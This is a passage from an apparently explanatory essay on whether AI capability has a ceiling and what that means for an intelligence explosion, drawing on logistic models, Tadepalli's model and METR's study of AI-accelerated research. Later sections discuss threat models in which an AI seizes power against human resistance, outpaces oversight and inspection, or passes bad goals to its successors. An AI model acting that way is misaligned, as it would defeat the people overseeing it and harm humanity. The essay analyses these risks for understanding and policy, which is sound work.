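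Self-improvement might stop well below Chollet's optimality bound, for example if neural networks are poor learners compared with the best possible ones. It might also continue after reaching the bound, as long as developers can add data and hardware.

To see how a ceiling affects growth, we can use the logistic equation, which Ord mentions as a simple model:

growth in A per year = k × A × (1 − A/K)

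K is the ceiling. When A is far below K, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, that part shrinks toward zero and growth slows to a stop. Suppose ability starts at 1, today's level, and would double every year without a ceiling.

| Years from now | Ceiling at 2 | Ceiling at 100 | Ceiling at 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
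| 2 | 1.60 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 7.48 | 7.99 | 8 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 24.4 | 31.9 | 32 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 91.2 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 2.00 | 99.7 | 7,662 | 32,768 |

The effect of a ceiling at 2 is visible early, because growth falls from 33 percent in the first year to 20 percent in the second and 11 percent in the third. We would expect roughly this under claim 2 once machines have caught up with able people.

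The higher ceilings are much harder to tell apart. After one year, the AI with a ceiling at 100 is 1 percent behind the one with a ceiling at 10,000, and no existing test of AI could detect that. After three years it has reached 7.48 and is about 6 percent behind, but an AI with no ceiling and a doubling time of 12.4 months, instead of 12, would have reached the same level. The difference becomes obvious only after about five years, when the AI with the lower ceiling is already a quarter of the way to it.

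Fast progress is therefore evidence against a ceiling just above today's AI, but we can learn almost nothing from it about whether the ceiling is at 100 times today's level or 10,000 times. Ord similarly concludes that, without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

### More researchers or better ones

Some well-known models of an intelligence explosion use A to mean efficiency, or how much AI work a company gets from a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord points out that this is really an "efficiency explosion", because it produces more researchers without making any of them more intelligent.

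Whether progress accelerates depends on two opposing effects. More researchers find improvements faster, although doubling their number less than doubles their output because they duplicate some of each other's work. Meanwhile, the remaining improvements become harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers, who together then work 1.41 times as fast. If the next doubling is 1.23 times as hard as the last, it takes 13 percent less time, so progress accelerates. If it is 1.62 times as hard, it takes 15 percent more time, and progress slows.

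Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that this leaves out half of the problem. Under the usual models, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much it gets done per unit of computing on those tasks.

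An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but how fast people do the rest still limits progress. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers are spread over more tasks. A company with enough computing power for 1,000 AI workers still has 1,000 after they learn to do twice as many kinds of work.

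Tadepalli then estimated both from recent data. AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that an explosion requires. The result for capability was much stronger. Based on METR's time horizons, Tadepalli estimated that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before.

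The estimates are very uncertain, so Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible values. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs. In another 37 percent, capability improved fast enough for an explosion but efficiency didn't. No explosions occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the values only reflect the range of published evidence. The model also leaves out the computing power that companies need to run experiments and train new models, either of which could slow progress.

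Efficiency in Tadepalli's model means compute efficiency, while Chollet's bound is on sample efficiency. A machine could be as good as possible at learning from data and still be improved to run on a thousandth of the compute. Compute efficiency also has a limit, but the model's equations don't include one. They can therefore show how an intelligence explosion might start, but not where it would end.

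### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In November 2026, METR published its study of Anthropic, the most detailed by an outsider so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and reviewed internal data on tests, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

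The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's index of test scores, on which one-point gains may not all represent the same amount of progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Chollet's 2017 argument, at least in the short run.

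Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions within a week. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4 percent. Unless companies deliberately slow down, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI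 will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Most of their methods point to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from METR's estimate. If the real speed-up is 1.3, these methods all give dates that are too early. But a low ceiling wouldn't make the first forecast wrong, because a company might prefer AI researchers no more talented than its best people if they worked much faster and it could run a hundred thousand of them.

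Naam (2026) is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* His best-known example is older, and Magnus Vinding quotes it in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel uses computers to design chips, and better chips give it better computers to design the next ones. This loop has run for decades and has changed our lives tremendously, but it has not led to runaway improvement.

Intel's case fits the model of two opposing effects. Economists have estimated that it took 18 times as many researchers to keep chips improving at the same rate in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so the rising difficulty cancelled out the better tools. But Intel had to hire and train those researchers, because a chip can't do an engineer's job. If AI can, each improvement adds directly to the research staff. METR's figures, published less than six weeks after Naam's essay, suggest this has begun. A doubled pace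 is far short of an explosion, though, and Naam could still be right that the pace will level off.

### Near-omniscience

A ceiling most undermines the idea that a superintelligence could work out almost anything from almost nothing. In his 2008 essay "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky wrote that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He didn't say that it would believe the hypothesis, and it would have no reason to, because Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by only about one part in a billion for an apple near the Earth's surface. A webcam that divides the fall into a thousand pixels is about a million times too coarse to show the difference, and no amount of thinking can recover information that the picture doesn't contain.

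Solomonoff's theory leads to the same conclusion, since even his ideal method needs data to distinguish one hypothesis from another. Weather forecasts are limited in the same way, because gusts that nobody measured eventually affect the weather. A limit on data defeats the very few arguments about superintelligence that depend on omniscience, such as the claim that it would foresee every countermeasure or design a perfect drug without testing it.

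### A decisive advantage over humanity

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to take complete control of the world. Such a lead depends on the gap between two sides, so it doesn't require unbounded intelligence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine doesn't have to be all-powerful to be dangerous, only far enough ahead of us to win. Yudkowsky had made the same point in his earlier reply to Chollet, using the comparison of a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still too hot for a heat-resistant suit to protect you.

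Claim 1 alone does not answer this. Claim 2 would answer it only if it held for the abilities that decide conflicts, such as engineering, hacking, planning and persuasion, and if speed and copying added little. The results in mathematics and persuasion make that hard to believe.

The best reply is that machines may become far more capable than we are, but that advantage may not be enough, because people start with nearly all of the factories, power stations, laboratories and soldiers. A large enough lead in resources can make up for a large gap in skill. In chess, for example, a strong player with an extra rook and plenty of time can probably hold the engine Leela to an even score. People could also use other AI systems to defend themselves, as long as those systems did what they were told.

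This reply shows that Yudkowsky and Soares can't take "enough" for granted, but it doesn't show that we are safe. Even with an extra rook, Nakamura lost to Leela when he had less time to think, and machines are likely to be faster than people in most conflicts. A chess program also can't persuade its opponent to hand over a piece, whereas companies are already giving AI systems access to their money, code and networks because it is profitable. The outcome depends on how much people hand over and how quickly, and a ceiling well above human ability doesn't determine either.

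A ceiling could do more to limit one AI company's advantage over another. Suppose two companies' AIs follow the curve with a ceiling at 100, one a year behind the other. At first the leader's AI is about twice as capable. After ten years its lead is only 9 percent, because it has almost stopped improving. This helps the second company only if the leader hasn't used its early advantage to shut it out.

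### Outpacing oversight

In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, published a paper with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, they warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act. They worry that AI may improve faster than anyone can check it.

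This argument depends on how much AI changes during an inspection, and hardly at all on how high the ceiling is. METR's study took eleven weeks. At twice the old pace, models improve as much in that time as they used to in 22 weeks, and at ten times the old pace, as much as they used to in more than two years. The inspectors would then be describing systems the company had long since replaced.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that their risk of causing a catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, almost four months later.

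Ord adds that self-improvement could bring bigger jumps from one model to the next, so society would have less chance to learn from problems in intermediate models. A single AI with bad goals could also corrupt all its successors. A low ceiling would limit the harm, and inspectors could catch up once progress levelled off. But in the logistic example with a ceiling of 100, they would have to wait about ten years.

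### Vast benefits

I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. This requires only a machine that can take over all further inventing, not unbounded intelligence. Much less capable AI would also change the world. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in 2018. If a developer could run nine million copies of an AI as good as the average researcher, the world's research workforce would roughly double, even if no machine ever surpassed the best human scientist.

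A ceiling would rule out growth that speeds up forever, and a limit on data would rule out cures that need no experiments. But most of the expected benefits would remain even if claim 2 were true, because they come from having far more competent workers at a low price.

The arguments about danger depend more on where the ceiling lies than the arguments about benefits do. A hospital that needs a thousand more competent radiologists gains just as much whether or not any of them is a genius. But a machine that tries to seize power has to beat people trying to stop it, so a ceiling close to human ability would make its task harder.
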